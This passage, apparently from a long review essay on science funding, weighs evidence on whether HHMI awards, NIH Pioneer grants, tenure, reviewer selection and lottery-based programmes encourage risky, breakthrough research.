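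Students and junior researchers may also have sorted themselves, with those who wanted to try unusual ideas joining HHMI laboratories because they offered more freedom. The investigators trained almost five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as the controls did, and Azoulay and colleagues find this form of sorting plausible. If it occurred, the award affected the laboratory's work even if the investigator leading it took no more risks than before. A funder that gave every laboratory the same terms might not see the same benefit, because the laboratories would compete for the same adventurous students.

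### Money, flops and risk

Investigators received more money as well as better terms. According to Nintil's more recent figures, the HHMI award is about $1 million a year, nearly three times an average R01. Investigators gave up some NIH funding in return. They had received 35% more of it than the controls before appointment, but 18% less by the end of their careers. Still, an award of that size would raise most laboratories' total budgets by far more than 39%. If the awards of the 1990s were similarly large, investigators published no more papers per dollar than the controls, and probably fewer. Weighting for earlier NIH grants does not correct for this, because the extra money came with the award.

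More money could also have produced more highly cited papers. A laboratory that can afford the newest instruments may get better results from the same safe project. The study had no group of scientists who received as much money as the investigators but had to follow a fixed plan and face strict reviews, so it could not separate the effect of the money from that of the funding terms.

The increase in poorly cited papers is the most interesting evidence against both objections. If HHMI had only picked better scientists or given them better equipment, they would probably have published fewer of these papers. HHMI investigators' prestige might also draw attention to their work, but that should increase citations to their weak papers too.

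Investigators have more flops than controls, but the increase is slightly smaller than the increase in their total output. Suppose a typical control publishes 100 papers, of which ten are flops and five are in the top 1%. By the study's estimates, an investigator would publish 139 papers, with 13.5 flops and about 9.9 in the top 1%. The share of flops barely changes, from 10% to 9.7%, while the share of top papers rises from 5% to 7.1%.

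The investigators' best papers improved but their weakest did not, whereas a pure gain in quality would normally improve both. This pattern is consistent with more risk-taking, but also with laboratories putting their best people on a few ambitious projects and giving minor ones to a growing number of trainees. It does not show that a typical paper became more likely to fail. Unpublished failures do not appear in the data, however, so investigators may have abandoned more projects than the published record shows.

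It is fairly likely that the appointments increased the number of highly cited papers, by closer to 43% than 97%. It is harder to say how much of the increase came from tolerance of failure. The drop in keyword overlap and the increase in flops both suggest exploration, but the drop is modest and most of the extra flops would be expected from a larger laboratory.

Azoulay and colleagues also questioned how far the programme could grow. HHMI chooses a small number of exceptional scientists and has other eminent scientists judge them and give them feedback. Nintil suggests that any system relying on personal knowledge of researchers will be either very expensive or confined to an elite. The institute had more than 300 investigators in 2018, while the NIH supports many thousands of scientists. A larger programme would have to include scientists with less evidence that they choose risks well,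 and it would need far more reviewers who could tell a sensible failure from a careless one.

### The NIH Director's Pioneer Award

In 2004, the NIH began its own experiment with this kind of funding, the Director's Pioneer Award. Biomedical researchers had complained that R01 applications discouraged risk-taking because they required detailed experimental plans and preliminary data showing the approach was feasible. According to the NIH's page on the award, they also wanted the agency to give more weight to an applicant's past innovations. Scientists applied with a short outline of their research and a record of their work. The award offered about $700,000 a year for up to five years and required recipients to spend half of their research time on the research it funded.

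*An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award (NDPA) Program* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) compared the 35 scientists who won the award between 2004 and 2006 with similar R01 grantees, randomly chosen R01 grantees, HHMI investigators and Pioneer finalists who had not won. The finalists were a valuable addition because they had almost been chosen in the same selection process, and the HHMI study had no such group.

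The evaluation used expert ratings as well as citations. The team asked each scientist to name their best papers and, where necessary, used its own rules to bring the list up to five. Ninety-four experts then rated 1,923 papers for impact and innovation. According to Nintil, Pioneers and HHMI investigators scored about equally overall, followed by the finalists, the similar R01 grantees and then the randomly chosen R01 grantees. The lower quartile of the Pioneers' ratings was close to the upper quartile of the similar R01 grantees' ratings.

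The typical Pioneer paper was cited no more than a typical paper by a similar R01 grantee. The Pioneers' average was higher because a few of their papers were cited exceptionally often. Their papers also took longer to appear, as one might expect of unfamiliar projects. About 50% of the Pioneers' papers were in the top 1% of journals, compared with 30% for similar grantees.

Finalists were not perfect controls. They had slightly fewer citations than the winners before the award, and afterwards their output was much like that of the similar R01 grantees, apart from one extremely successful paper. The gap between winners and finalists seems to have widened, which suggests that the award helped. But the judges also considered research plans, and they turned down some excellent applicants because their ideas were too close to their existing work or would probably find other funding. Some finalists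 may therefore have been as capable as the winners but had more conservative plans, which would have led to fewer surprising papers regardless of funding.

An earlier evaluation found that 80% of unsuccessful applicants pursued their ideas at least in part without the award, and 24% did everything they had planned, using other grants or working without funding. The ordinary funding system made the work harder for these applicants but did not prevent it. The award may have made more difference to the majority who carried out only some of their plans or none.

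In the earlier evaluation, 21 winners answered a question about what had happened to their projects. Seven had changed what they planned to study, and six thought the project had failed. This suggests that the award funded uncertain work and that scientists used their freedom to change course. However, there are no matching figures for R01 grantees, some of whom would no doubt also report failures and changes of plan.

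The Pioneer awardees published fewer than 300 papers, about half as many as the same money would have bought in randomly chosen R01s. Lal and colleagues also drew 30 random sets of R01s, each costing as much as the Pioneer programme, and most of these sets had more total citations than the Pioneers' work. The Pioneers' most highly cited papers did better than those from the random sets, but so did those of the similar R01 grantees, and the evaluation gave no figure per dollar for this measure.

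Whether that is a good bargain depends on what the NIH wanted. If it cared about the total amount of useful research, it could have funded more with ordinary grants. If a single major discovery is worth more than many solid papers, the award could still have been worth its cost. A funder might also prefer to start many projects and end the unpromising ones early, a strategy that a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues supports. Nintil objects that scientists who expect the funder to end slow projects will not propose ideas that need years to show promise.

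The comparison between Pioneers and HHMI investigators is also hard to interpret. The two groups did about equally well, although the experts rated the investigators' work slightly higher for impact and innovation. HHMI paid more and its investigators could expect support for much longer, so perhaps years beyond the first five add little. But the investigators were also younger, and the experts found that they did less research with direct clinical uses and more with difficult or unproven techniques, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of 15 years of support rather than five.

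### The move to seven-year terms

HHMI extended its terms from five years to seven in 2018. Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter* said the purpose was to let scientists take on difficult and even riskier work. HHMI chose 19 investigators from 675 eligible applicants and would give each about $8 million over the term, including support for a guaranteed two-year transition period, according to the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute (2018). In 2024, HHMI chose 26 people from almost 1,000 applicants and offered each about $11 million, according to MIT (2024).

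HHMI can renew these terms indefinitely after a successful review, and has opened the programme to scientists at any career stage after at least seven years in an independent faculty post. If the four-to-five-year delay in the earlier study is typical, a review after five years would come just as the results of new projects began to appear, while a review after seven could consider two or three years of results. But the investigators of 2018 and later also have larger awards and were chosen through open competitions, so comparing them with those of the 1990s would not isolate the effect of the extra two years.

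## The argument that tenure weakens the incentive to do good research

Tenure rewards success early in a career, unlike Manso's contract, which saves its rewards for late success. A professor who publishes enough during probation gets a permanent job, and the university then has much less to offer or threaten them with. In a 2007 blog post quoted in *Tenure: Threat or Menace?*, the economist Steven Levitt wrote that professors face strong incentives early on and "very weak incentives forever after".

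Cater, Lew and Pivato, in *The Efficiency of Tenure Contracts in Academic Employment*, argue that universities in effect require no research after tenure. They cite two legal scholars who reviewed US case law in 1988 and 1992 and mentioned no case of a university dismissing a tenured professor mainly for doing too little research. More universities can now dismiss tenured professors who underperform. In a 1989 survey, 36.4% of tenured faculty at institutions without doctoral programmes reported no current research and no publications in the past two years. At institutions that grant doctorates, only 4.7% did. If tenure reduces research at those institutions, it must do so mostly by slowing people down, since few stop altogether.

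Tenure may also work as a screen, which Tripodi and colleagues list as a possible function along with incentives and exploration. The university watches researchers for several years and keeps those who seem likely to work hard without the threat of losing their jobs. Research output should hold up after tenure if the screen works well, and fall if probation works mainly as an incentive.

Luck makes this harder to test, as it did in the HHMI comparison. If universities grant tenure to people who have just had a lucky run, their output will fall afterwards even if they work as hard as before.

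### Hiring people better than oneself

Carmichael (1988), in *Incentives in Academics*, gave a reason for tenure unrelated to risk. He later explained it in the Canadian magazine *Policy Options* by comparing universities with sports teams. A team's managers know the game well enough to choose replacements, so they can drop players after a bad season. A dean trained in mathematics cannot tell which young historian is the most promising, so universities let the existing professors choose. After enough years, though, the dean can see which professors are contributing least.

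Suppose a dean dismisses the weakest of a department's ten professors and asks the other nine to choose a replacement. The weakest of the nine will probably be dismissed next unless the department hires someone worse. Stronger professors have reason to worry too, because research output usually falls with age. Carmichael wrote that to hire someone better than yourself would be "asking to be fired". With tenure, professors can recommend the best candidate without risking their own jobs.

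The theory also fits two other university practices. Universities pay weak professors to leave or retire early, and in a budget crisis they may close a whole department. Dismissing the weakest member of each department would punish professors for having hired better colleagues, but neither of these practices does.

If Carmichael is right, tenure can be justified even if it doesn't encourage risky research. A university could accept losing some research after tenure because tenure helps it hire well. His argument applies only where professors create new knowledge, and he saw no good case for tenure in schools or colleges that only teach existing knowledge.

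One objection is that existing professors are not the only experts. *Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection Reconsidered* (2010), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that administrators could consult scholars at other universities, in government and in industry. Long fixed contracts might also help, because a professor guaranteed a job for ten years has little to fear from a new recruit.

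Cater and colleagues object that Carmichael's model makes a professor's output depend on ability but not on effort. The model also assumes that expected output stays constant throughout a career. It therefore cannot show any loss of effort after tenure, and so may make tenure look better than it is.

Their own explanation is about tuition income. Students prefer universities whose professors have strong research records, and a good record keeps attracting them for years. A university that dismissed a professor after a bad spell would lose the benefit of their earlier successes. In their model, the most profitable rule is therefore a high standard at first, when the professor has no record for the university to lose, and no minimum later. The university should also expect effort to decline with age, because a discovery made late in a career has fewer years in which to attract students. Tolerating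 a fall in research after tenure could then be profitable for the university, even if the public would have preferred more discoveries.

### Economists before and after tenure

The best-known evidence that tenured professors do not take more risks comes from Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep's *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (2018). They used CVs and archived web pages to list everyone who had worked in one of the top 50 US economics or finance departments between 1996 and 2014. Of the 2,763 people they found, 2,092 had received tenure before 2014. The main analysis covers 980 people whom they could follow from five years before tenure to ten years after.

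Brogaard and colleagues dated each person's tenure by first working out each university's usual practice from CVs that gave the year of tenure. Most universities granted tenure on promotion from assistant to associate professor. The researchers asked departments about unclear cases and checked a random sample of dates with the professors or their colleagues. They expect any remaining errors to be no more than a year or two.

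They then counted each person's papers in 51 leading economics and finance journals, giving each author of a two-author paper half the credit. They called a paper a "home run" if it was among the 10% most cited of its year, counting citations up to 2014, and a "bomb" if it was in the bottom 10%.

Papers and home runs both peaked around tenure and then fell for a decade.

| | Fall in the first two years after tenure | Further fall over the next eight years |
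|---|---|---|
| All papers | About 30% | 15% |
| Home runs | About 30% | 35% |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | 29% | 32% |
| Home runs, public universities | 43% | 44% |
| Home runs, private universities | 25% | 32% |

Ten years after tenure, the economists were publishing about 40% fewer papers than at the peak, and the chance that any one paper would be a home run had fallen from 20% to 15%. Together, these declines meant about 55% fewer home runs. Bombs rose by 35% between the second and tenth years.

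Brogaard and colleagues attribute much of the early fall to timing, because universities tend to grant tenure after a run of successes and candidates hurry to finish papers before the decision. They base their argument on the slower decline that followed. In a 2017 draft, they explained that taking more risks should produce more home runs as well as more bombs. Only the bombs increased, so they concluded that tenured economists took fewer risks.

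A year earlier, the first draft, *Why do we tenure?* (2016), had drawn a different conclusion from much the same figures: the decline most likely meant that professors were making less effort. It cited a similar rise and fall around promotion to full professor, which usually brings a large pay rise and removes another reason to strive. However, output peaked two years before that promotion, which the draft could not explain. Fewer home runs and more bombs could result from less effort or from less ambitious projects, and some economists even read the decline as a sign of more risk-taking.

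### Age, committee work and new subjects

Researchers' output tends to rise and then fall with age, so tenure might just coincide with the natural peak. To check this, Brogaard and colleagues grouped 1,331 economists by how long they had taken to get tenure. Those tenured in their fifth year peaked in that year, and those tenured in their seventh year peaked just before it. The peaks were less clear among people who took longer.

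This is good evidence that the peak follows the tenure decision rather than age. But a productive spell also brings tenure sooner, so an earlier peak would go with earlier tenure even if tenure changed nobody's behaviour. The check also follows people for only five years after tenure, so it provides little evidence of how much ageing contributed to the rest of the decline.

Tenured professors also have more committee work, and some run departments or take up consulting. Brogaard and colleagues reply that busy people would give up their least promising projects first, which should raise the share of home runs, but the share fell. They assume that professors can recognise their best projects and still give them enough time. A head of department who spends half as long on every paper might well publish fewer home runs and more bombs, even if their willingness to take risks hasn't changed.

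Another possibility is that tenured economists lose citations because they explore new subjects. Brogaard and colleagues checked 16,280 papers for first-time co-authors, journals and subject areas, and found no increase in any of them after tenure. This result is useful because it does not depend on citations. But it covers only the 51 economics and finance journals, so an economist who spent five years writing a book, or began publishing in psychology, would look inactive.

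The later decline, 15% for papers and 35% for home runs, was the same among 333 economists who had started their careers at ten elite universities. It was also the same among those tenured by 1994, whose papers had all had at least ten years to collect citations. Weak departments and slow recognition therefore do not seem to explain the decline, although some important ideas take longer than ten years to catch on. Home runs fell less at private universities, which have more freedom over pay, and this is weak evidence that better contracts could help.

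### How large is the fall?

The percentages above all compare output with the tenure year, when it was at an unusually high peak. Before any statistical adjustment, the economists published 0.155 fewer papers a year in the five years before tenure than in the tenure year, and 0.178 fewer in the five years after. The difference is only 0.023 papers a year, or about one paper every 43 years. Output fell clearly below its pre-tenure average only six to ten years after tenure, when it was 0.237 papers a year below the peak.

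This comparison somewhat understates the fall after tenure, because new professors have had little time to publish. Adjusting for calendar year and for differences between people makes the fall much larger. Output is then 0.092 papers below its peak in the years before tenure and 0.226 below it in the first five years after. But everyone in the sample received tenure, and for each of them calendar year and years since tenure rise together. Without people who never had tenure, the adjustment cannot cleanly separate a decline after tenure from a trend across the profession.

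The choice of starting point may also help explain why an earlier study by Li and Ou-Yang found no statistically significant change after tenure among 249 economics and finance professors. In their 2016 draft, Brogaard and colleagues blamed the study's small sample and its use of simple averages, which can hide a rise before tenure and a fall after it.

The study's most serious weakness is that it has no comparison group. Ideally, it would isolate the effect of tenure by also following similar economists who stayed in research on renewable contracts. The main results also rely on citations alone to infer risk, which leaves out unpublished failures. And economics may be unusual, which is one reason to look at the 15 disciplines that Tripodi and colleagues studied.

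Brogaard and colleagues warned readers not to treat their study as "an indictment of the institution of tenure". They had examined only one of tenure's possible effects. The prospect of tenure may make people work harder before they get it, and may attract talented people who dislike risk and would otherwise want higher pay.

### Reforms in Germany and Italy

Two national reforms provide the comparison groups that the American study lacked. In Germany, professors' pay used to rise automatically with age. A reform gave newly appointed professors a flat basic salary plus bonuses, which could more than double their monthly pay. They could negotiate a bonus when they took a job or received an outside offer, or earn one for their performance. Ytsma (2022), in *Effort and Selection Effects of Performance Pay in Knowledge Creation*, compared academics who started their first tenured post just before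 the reform with those who started just after it.

The new pay scheme increased the number of papers by 14 to 18%, or almost one extra paper per person every three years. Tenured professors evidently could have been working harder, as critics of tenure would expect. But the average quality of their papers fell by 9 to 10%, and they produced no more work of the highest quality. The increase in output was largest among the least productive academics, while those of medium ability wrote fewer high-quality papers than before. A university that restored incentives in this way would get more research but probably no more breakthroughs.

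Until 2010, assistant professors in Italy had permanent posts, with tenure almost guaranteed after three years. A reform replaced these posts with fixed-term contracts and set minimum publication standards for promotion. In *The Effects of Tenure-Track Systems on Selection and Productivity in Economics*, Nieddu, Nisticò and Pandolfi (2025) compared economics with fields in which fewer PhD graduates become academics. They found that fewer economics PhD graduates took jobs at Italian universities after the reform, and that the most talented were especially likely to go elsewhere.

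For two years, Italian universities hired people both on the tenure track and into permanent posts. The tenure-track hires published about as many papers as the permanent ones, but more of them in high-ranked journals. The pressure of probation may have improved their work, but universities may also have offered the two kinds of post to different kinds of people. Nieddu and colleagues conclude that the reform could help or harm research overall, depending on whether the better papers outweigh the loss of talented graduates.

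## The argument that funders' choices matter more than the terms they offer

A funder can offer long grants and forgive early failure yet still pay for little risky research, because its reviewers may reject the scientists who would have attempted it. Other scientists see who wins and may learn to write safer proposals. If this happens often, longer or more flexible grants will make little difference until funders also change how they choose whom to fund.

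Azoulay and Greenblatt conducted the largest study of the question. They could not see rejected applications, so they studied which existing grants the NIH renewed. Renewal is both a choice by the funder and one of the terms of funding, since Manso's lenient funder renews after an early failure. Their results therefore bear on his theory as well as on the argument about selection.

### Which grants the NIH renews

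Azoulay and Greenblatt studied R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015, 45.2% of which the NIH renewed at the end of a funding cycle. They scored the papers from each cycle on four measures of risk: the citation gap between the best and worst paper, disruption, pivoting and standing out. They then compared renewal rates, allowing for differences in review committee, year, and the investigators' age, citations and earlier funding.

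The table shows how far renewal rates at each extreme differed from those of grants in between, in percentage points.

| Measure of risk | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst paper | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

In the disruption row, the tenths are based on how a grant's most disruptive paper ranks among all biomedical papers of that year. In the other three rows, they are based on how grants rank against one another.

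On the first measure, these figures imply that the NIH renewed about 51.5% of the safest grants and 42% of the riskiest. If those rates applied at every renewal, 14 in 100 of the safest grants would be renewed three times, compared with 7 in 100 of the riskiest. Azoulay and Greenblatt found no sign that the penalty for risk shrinks at later renewals.

In every row, though, more than half of the gap comes from the high renewal rate of the safest grants. For disruption the share is four-fifths, and the most disruptive grants were renewed more often than slightly less disruptive ones. Reviewers seem to have favoured steady, cumulative work more than they penalised the boldest work.

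Advance approval did not protect scientists who changed direction. Azoulay and Greenblatt compared grants whose original proposals departed from the investigator's earlier work with grants whose proposals stayed close to it, and found about the same penalty for pivoting in both groups.

A grant can also end because the scientist never applied to renew it, but this was probably uncommon. In 2015, 34.5% of renewal applications succeeded and the NIH renewed 35.9% of the grants in the sample. The two figures would be much further apart if many scientists had not applied.

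Azoulay and Greenblatt call their estimates a lower bound on the penalty for risk. Every grant in the sample had already won funding once, so the sample excludes proposals that reviewers rejected as too risky at the start. It also excludes grants that produced no papers, which probably include many risky projects that failed. Scientists who expect the NIH to be cautious may also take their riskiest ideas elsewhere.

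These are good reasons to think that the data leave out some of the penalty, but they hold only if reviewers were reacting to risk. A badly run laboratory may also publish uneven work and drift between topics. If reviewers noticed the bad management, the estimates could be too high.

### Is the penalty too large?

Some penalty for risk may be sensible. Scientists tend to be overconfident about their own projects, and a bold idea that failed can leave the same record as a poor one. Hill and colleagues, whose study Franzoni and Veugelers review, also found that the impact of research falls steeply the further scientists move from their previous work. Reviewers who are wary of such moves may therefore be making a reasonable prediction. But an agency with thousands of projects can absorb failures that would close a single laboratory, so it has less reason to avoid risk than the scientists it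 funds.

Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for signs that the penalty for risk was too large. They reasoned that funders should be most tolerant when they know least about a project's value, as with a new field or investigator, because trying such projects teaches them the most. On most of their measures, they found the opposite. New investigators and those working on novel subjects were penalized more for risk, while members of the National Academy of Sciences were penalized less. Some of these estimates are imprecise, especially those for Academy members, who were few. At the highest levels of novelty, the extra penalty appeared only for pivoting and standing out.

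Reviewers may judge newcomers more harshly for uneven results because they know less about their work. A reviewer who has read an established scientist's work for 20 years will learn little from one disappointing paper. With a newcomer, the latest results are most of what the reviewer has to go on, so the same mixed record should change the reviewer's opinion more, even if the reviewer has no dislike of risk.

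The other test borrows an idea from Gary Becker's economics of discrimination. If an employer demands more of one group of applicants, the people it hires from that group should be better than its other hires. Among grants that the NIH renewed, those with riskier records later produced papers that patents cited more often. This held for all four measures, although the result for the citation gap reversed once Azoulay and Greenblatt allowed for how productive the grant had been before renewal.

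This suggests that reviewers set a higher bar for risky work, but renewed risky projects could do better on average even if reviewers held all projects to the same standard. Suppose reviewers renew every project with an expected value of at least 10. If the safe projects above that line are worth 10 to 12 and the risky ones 10 to 30, the risky projects will have the higher average. A stronger test would compare the risky and safe projects that only just won renewal. There is strong evidence that the NIH renews risky grants less often, but only suggestive evidence that it renews too few of them.

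### What happens before and during the panel meeting

Studies of new applications can show how reviewers act before a project has any results. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, reviewers score proposals independently, and then a panel meets to recommend winners. Feliciani and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of the foundation's decisions in a working paper, *Selecting for novelty*. Franzoni, a co-author, summarises the results in her review with Veugelers.

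Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel meetings, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score and budget in the same call. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals overall. For 1,000 novel proposals, a penalty of this size would reduce the number funded from 214 to between 194 and 199.

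Because the comparison holds the earlier scores constant, it suggests that the meeting caused the difference. Panels that need to agree may settle on proposals that nobody objects to. Criticism also seems to influence reviewers more than praise does. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite an experiment in which reviewers who saw others' scores lowered their own after criticism more than they raised them after praise. Panels may also have found real flaws in novel proposals that the first reviewers had missed, and the scores alone cannot rule this out.

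*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at Harvard Medical School that found a penalty for novelty even when reviewers did not meet. The team helped to run a real competition for research on endocrine disease and recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the field as reviewers. It randomly assigned each reviewer 15 of the 150 short proposals, which gave 2,130 pairings. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them, so neither reputation nor group pressure could affect the scores.

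Reviewers' scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals and fell only among the most novel. This may explain why individual reviewers at Novo Nordisk did not penalize novelty overall, since comparing novel with conventional proposals could average the rise and the fall together.

Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and the effect of novelty was similar in size. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more problems in work they know well. The result about expertise is causal because reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals. But Boudreau and colleagues could not randomize novelty, so they could not rule out that the most novel ideas were worse on average.

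The scoring forms may add to the problem. Franzoni and Veugelers report that reviewers give the soundness of a project's methods about twice the weight of its possible impact. Many forms also ask for impact as one number, so a project with a small chance of a great discovery can get the same score as one that will almost certainly produce a minor result. That may be fine for a funder that wants the best average return, but a funder hoping for a few breakthroughs loses the information it needs to find them.

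### Why studies of novelty disagree

In *Does the NIH Fund Edge Science?*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2018) used the age of the ideas in published papers to judge how novel the work was. They found that the NIH supported novel work more often than traditional work, largely because it preferred basic science to clinical research. If it had funded basic and clinical ideas at equal rates, it would also have funded novel and traditional work at equal rates. They also found that NIH support for work on the most recent advances had declined over several decades.

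The later version, *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science* (2020), reported that the NIH was less likely to fund papers on very recent ideas than papers on ideas that had had time to mature. Franzoni and Veugelers put the favoured age at seven to ten years. Some delay is unavoidable, since scientists need time to apply for a grant and carry out the work. Published papers also cannot show whether reviewers rejected newer ideas or scientists never proposed them. Bhattacharya has since become director of the NIH, where he can act on his findings. In 2025 he said, "We need to punish failure less" (Medical Economics, 2025).

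Azoulay and Greenblatt find that the NIH renews grants more often when they have produced novel papers, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias against novelty. Franzoni and Veugelers conclude that studies consistently show a disadvantage for research with the features of breakthroughs, but they discuss only Azoulay and Greenblatt's results on risk, not their finding on novelty.

Renewals may differ from first awards because reviewers already have papers to read. A new idea that has produced several publications by then is past its most doubtful stage. The Harvard reviewers had only a proposal, so they had much more reason to worry that a very unusual idea would not work.

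Competition for first awards is also tougher. In 2015, the NIH funded 16.1% of applications for new R01-type grants, less than half the success rate for renewals. When money is that short, one reviewer's doubts can lead to a proposal's rejection.

A bias against novelty at the first review could even produce the apparent preference for it at renewal. If reviewers accept only the very best novel proposals, those projects will tend to do well and be renewed. Azoulay and Greenblatt's patent test is based on the same reasoning. To check this, researchers would need to follow novel and conventional applications from the first review onwards, but the NIH does not normally release the applications it rejects.

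At a first review, reviewers can't know how disruptive the resulting papers will be or how widely their citations will vary. They can see only whether a plan moves into a new area or departs from what others are doing. The renewal study is therefore good evidence of how the NIH treats risky records, but the Harvard and Novo Nordisk studies are better evidence of how reviewers treat untested plans.

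### Proposals that divide reviewers

If risky proposals tend to split opinion, funders could look for disagreement instead of penalising it. The NIH mostly funds applications in order of their average score, which favours those that every reviewer finds fairly good. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) tested whether scientists with a record of NIH funding would also choose by average score. Participants saw the titles and abstracts of four real projects, each with 30 invented scores, and ranked them for funding.

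Participants were willing to accept an average score 0.1 points lower in return for an increase of one in the variance of the scores. For example, on the NIH's nine-point scale, reversed so that higher is better, a project that half of the reviewers score at 6 and the other half at 8 has an average of 7 and a variance of 1. A typical participant would value that project as highly as one that every reviewer scored at 7.1.

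Participants liked disagreement among reviewers more when the projects were close to their own field. This seems to contradict the Harvard finding that experts are harsher on proposals near their own field, but the tasks were different. The Harvard experts looked for strengths and weaknesses themselves, whereas Carson and colleagues showed people other reviewers' scores and asked what they made of them. An expert may be critical of a proposal and still understand why good scientists would disagree about it.

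In a separate experiment, participants who had to cut their budgets dropped the more disputed projects, but those who received extra money added few such projects. When money is tight, following the preferences of the closest experts would change about 10% of funding decisions, while following those of all participants would change about 5%. But the participants had no real money at stake, and their choices cannot show whether disputed projects turn out better.

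*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested this with later citations. A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Villum Foundation in Denmark gives each panel member one golden ticket in its Villum Experiment, a programme for unconventional research. Franzoni and Veugelers report simulations by Feliciani and colleagues in which golden tickets helped prevent a penalty against novel work.

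Wang examined 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, and asked which it should have accepted if it had had room for 10% more. Papers with the highest average scores were later cited more than those with one unusually keen reviewer, by an average of 7.75 percentile points. Choosing papers with one keen reviewer did about as well as choosing at random.

This weakens the case for golden tickets, but conference papers are a limited guide to grants. They report finished work, while grant reviewers judge plans. Reviewers can also give high scores freely, whereas someone with a single golden ticket has reason to save it for an exceptional proposal. And a selection method that lowers average citations could still lead to more of the rare successes a funder wants. Wang cites more encouraging evidence from ARPA-E, a US energy research agency whose programme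 directors can overrule reviewers. The directors tended to fund disputed proposals, and the projects' short-term performance did not noticeably suffer.

### Do scientists hold back their boldest ideas?

The penalties in these studies are too small to keep most risky work from getting funded. A scientist who swapped a novel proposal for a conventional one at Novo Nordisk would have raised their chance of funding by at most about two percentage points. Reviewers' choices would have a large effect on science only if many scientists avoided proposing risky work at all.

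Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists who had received Fast Grants, a private scheme that funded urgent Covid-19 research. In the survey, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them, for example by taking on more ambitious work or testing ideas that others doubted. This is evidence of frustration, but scientists given more freedom may not do what they said they would. Junior scientists whom the European Research Council had rejected provide better evidence, because their publications show that they moved away from novel work.

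Caution may also pass from one generation of researchers to the next. Franzoni and Veugelers describe work by Shibayama and colleagues, who found that PhD students pick up their supervisors' attitudes to risk and keep them for at least ten years after training. Students on grant-funded projects were less likely to take risks.

Yet scientists with a record of novel work do apply when a funder invites such work. In a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary breakthroughs, they were more likely than other scientists to apply, but less likely to win. In that programme at least, reviewers' choices limited novel work more than scientists' reluctance to apply did.

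### Programmes for high-risk research

Many funders have responded by setting up separate programmes for risky proposals, but most of these are small. In 2021, the NIH's high-risk programmes made 106 awards, which made up 1.4% of its R01-type awards and had an expected cost of $329 million over five years. Only about 5% of applications to these programmes succeed, according to Franzoni and Veugelers, so a scientist with a risky idea has better odds in the ordinary competition.

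Removing outside reviewers does not necessarily make a funder take more risks. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its programme directors award small exploratory grants without outside review. An evaluation cited by Franzoni and Veugelers found the scheme highly successful at producing transformative science. Yet the directors spent only a small part of the money available to them, which suggests that they too were reluctant to take risks.

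Austria's 1000 Ideas programme changes several parts of the selection process. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) began it in 2019 and offers €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. Applications are anonymous. The fund's scientific board checks that they are plausible and risky enough, and an international jury then decides which ones deserve funding. The fund uses a partial lottery to choose among those. It also tells applicants in advance that it accepts failure.

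The consultancy Technopolis evaluated the programme with the fund, and the Research on Research Institute published an account by one of its staff, Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*. Applicants' success depended less on their earlier citations and more on signs of novelty and interdisciplinary work than it did for the fund's conventional grants. The projects' citations also varied more widely. About a quarter of the grant holders said their projects had failed to achieve their original aims, yet most reported no trouble publishing.

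Vingre attributes much of the change in who wins to the lottery. A random draw cannot favour novel proposals. At most, it removes a penalty they would have faced in a final ranking. Any preference for novelty must have come from earlier steps, such as the board's test for risk, the hidden names or the jury's instructions. The winners may also have changed because different people applied. The wider spread in citations is consistent with more risk-taking, but small projects produce few papers, so their results vary more by chance.

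The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany offers a more direct comparison, because it used both a jury and a lottery to choose from the same preselected proposals. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* reports that the two groups of projects had very similar publications, patents and effects on careers. This suggests that a jury adds little once it has removed the weak proposals, so a funder can use a lottery without losing much quality. There is no sign in these results that the lottery found more breakthroughs.

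In interviews, 1000 Ideas grant holders said they felt more comfortable proposing speculative work than in conventional competitions. The selection process may not be the only reason, because the programme also openly accepts failure. FWF plans to keep the programme separate and start recording negative results and changes of direction, if its budget for 2027 to 2029 allows. It also wants to make it easier to continue successful projects under other programmes. At present, a scientist whose risky idea works has at most two years before having to persuade conventional reviewers to fund the rest.

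## Whether changing the terms of funding changes the research

HHMI and Austria's 1000 Ideas programme each choose unusual scientists and give them unusual terms, so their results cannot show how much the terms matter on their own. That would require comparing similar scientists on different terms, which is rarely possible because existing grants are so alike. The median grant at large US universities is worth $300,000 and lasts three years, and very few last longer than six. Myers and Tham (2023), who report these figures in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, therefore asked professors about hypothetical grants.

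### Imaginary grants of random size and length

Between October 2022 and March 2023, Myers and Tham emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 US universities. They analysed answers from 4,175 who did research, in fields from medicine to history. They asked each professor to imagine suddenly receiving a grant to spend on any research project, and randomly set its amount between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. The professors then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

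Because the terms were random, differences in the answers reflect the grant rather than the kind of person who applies for it. The table shows the share of professors who chose each change, and how many percentage points that share would move if the grant were twice as long or twice as large.

| Change | Chose it | Twice the length | Twice the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
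| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
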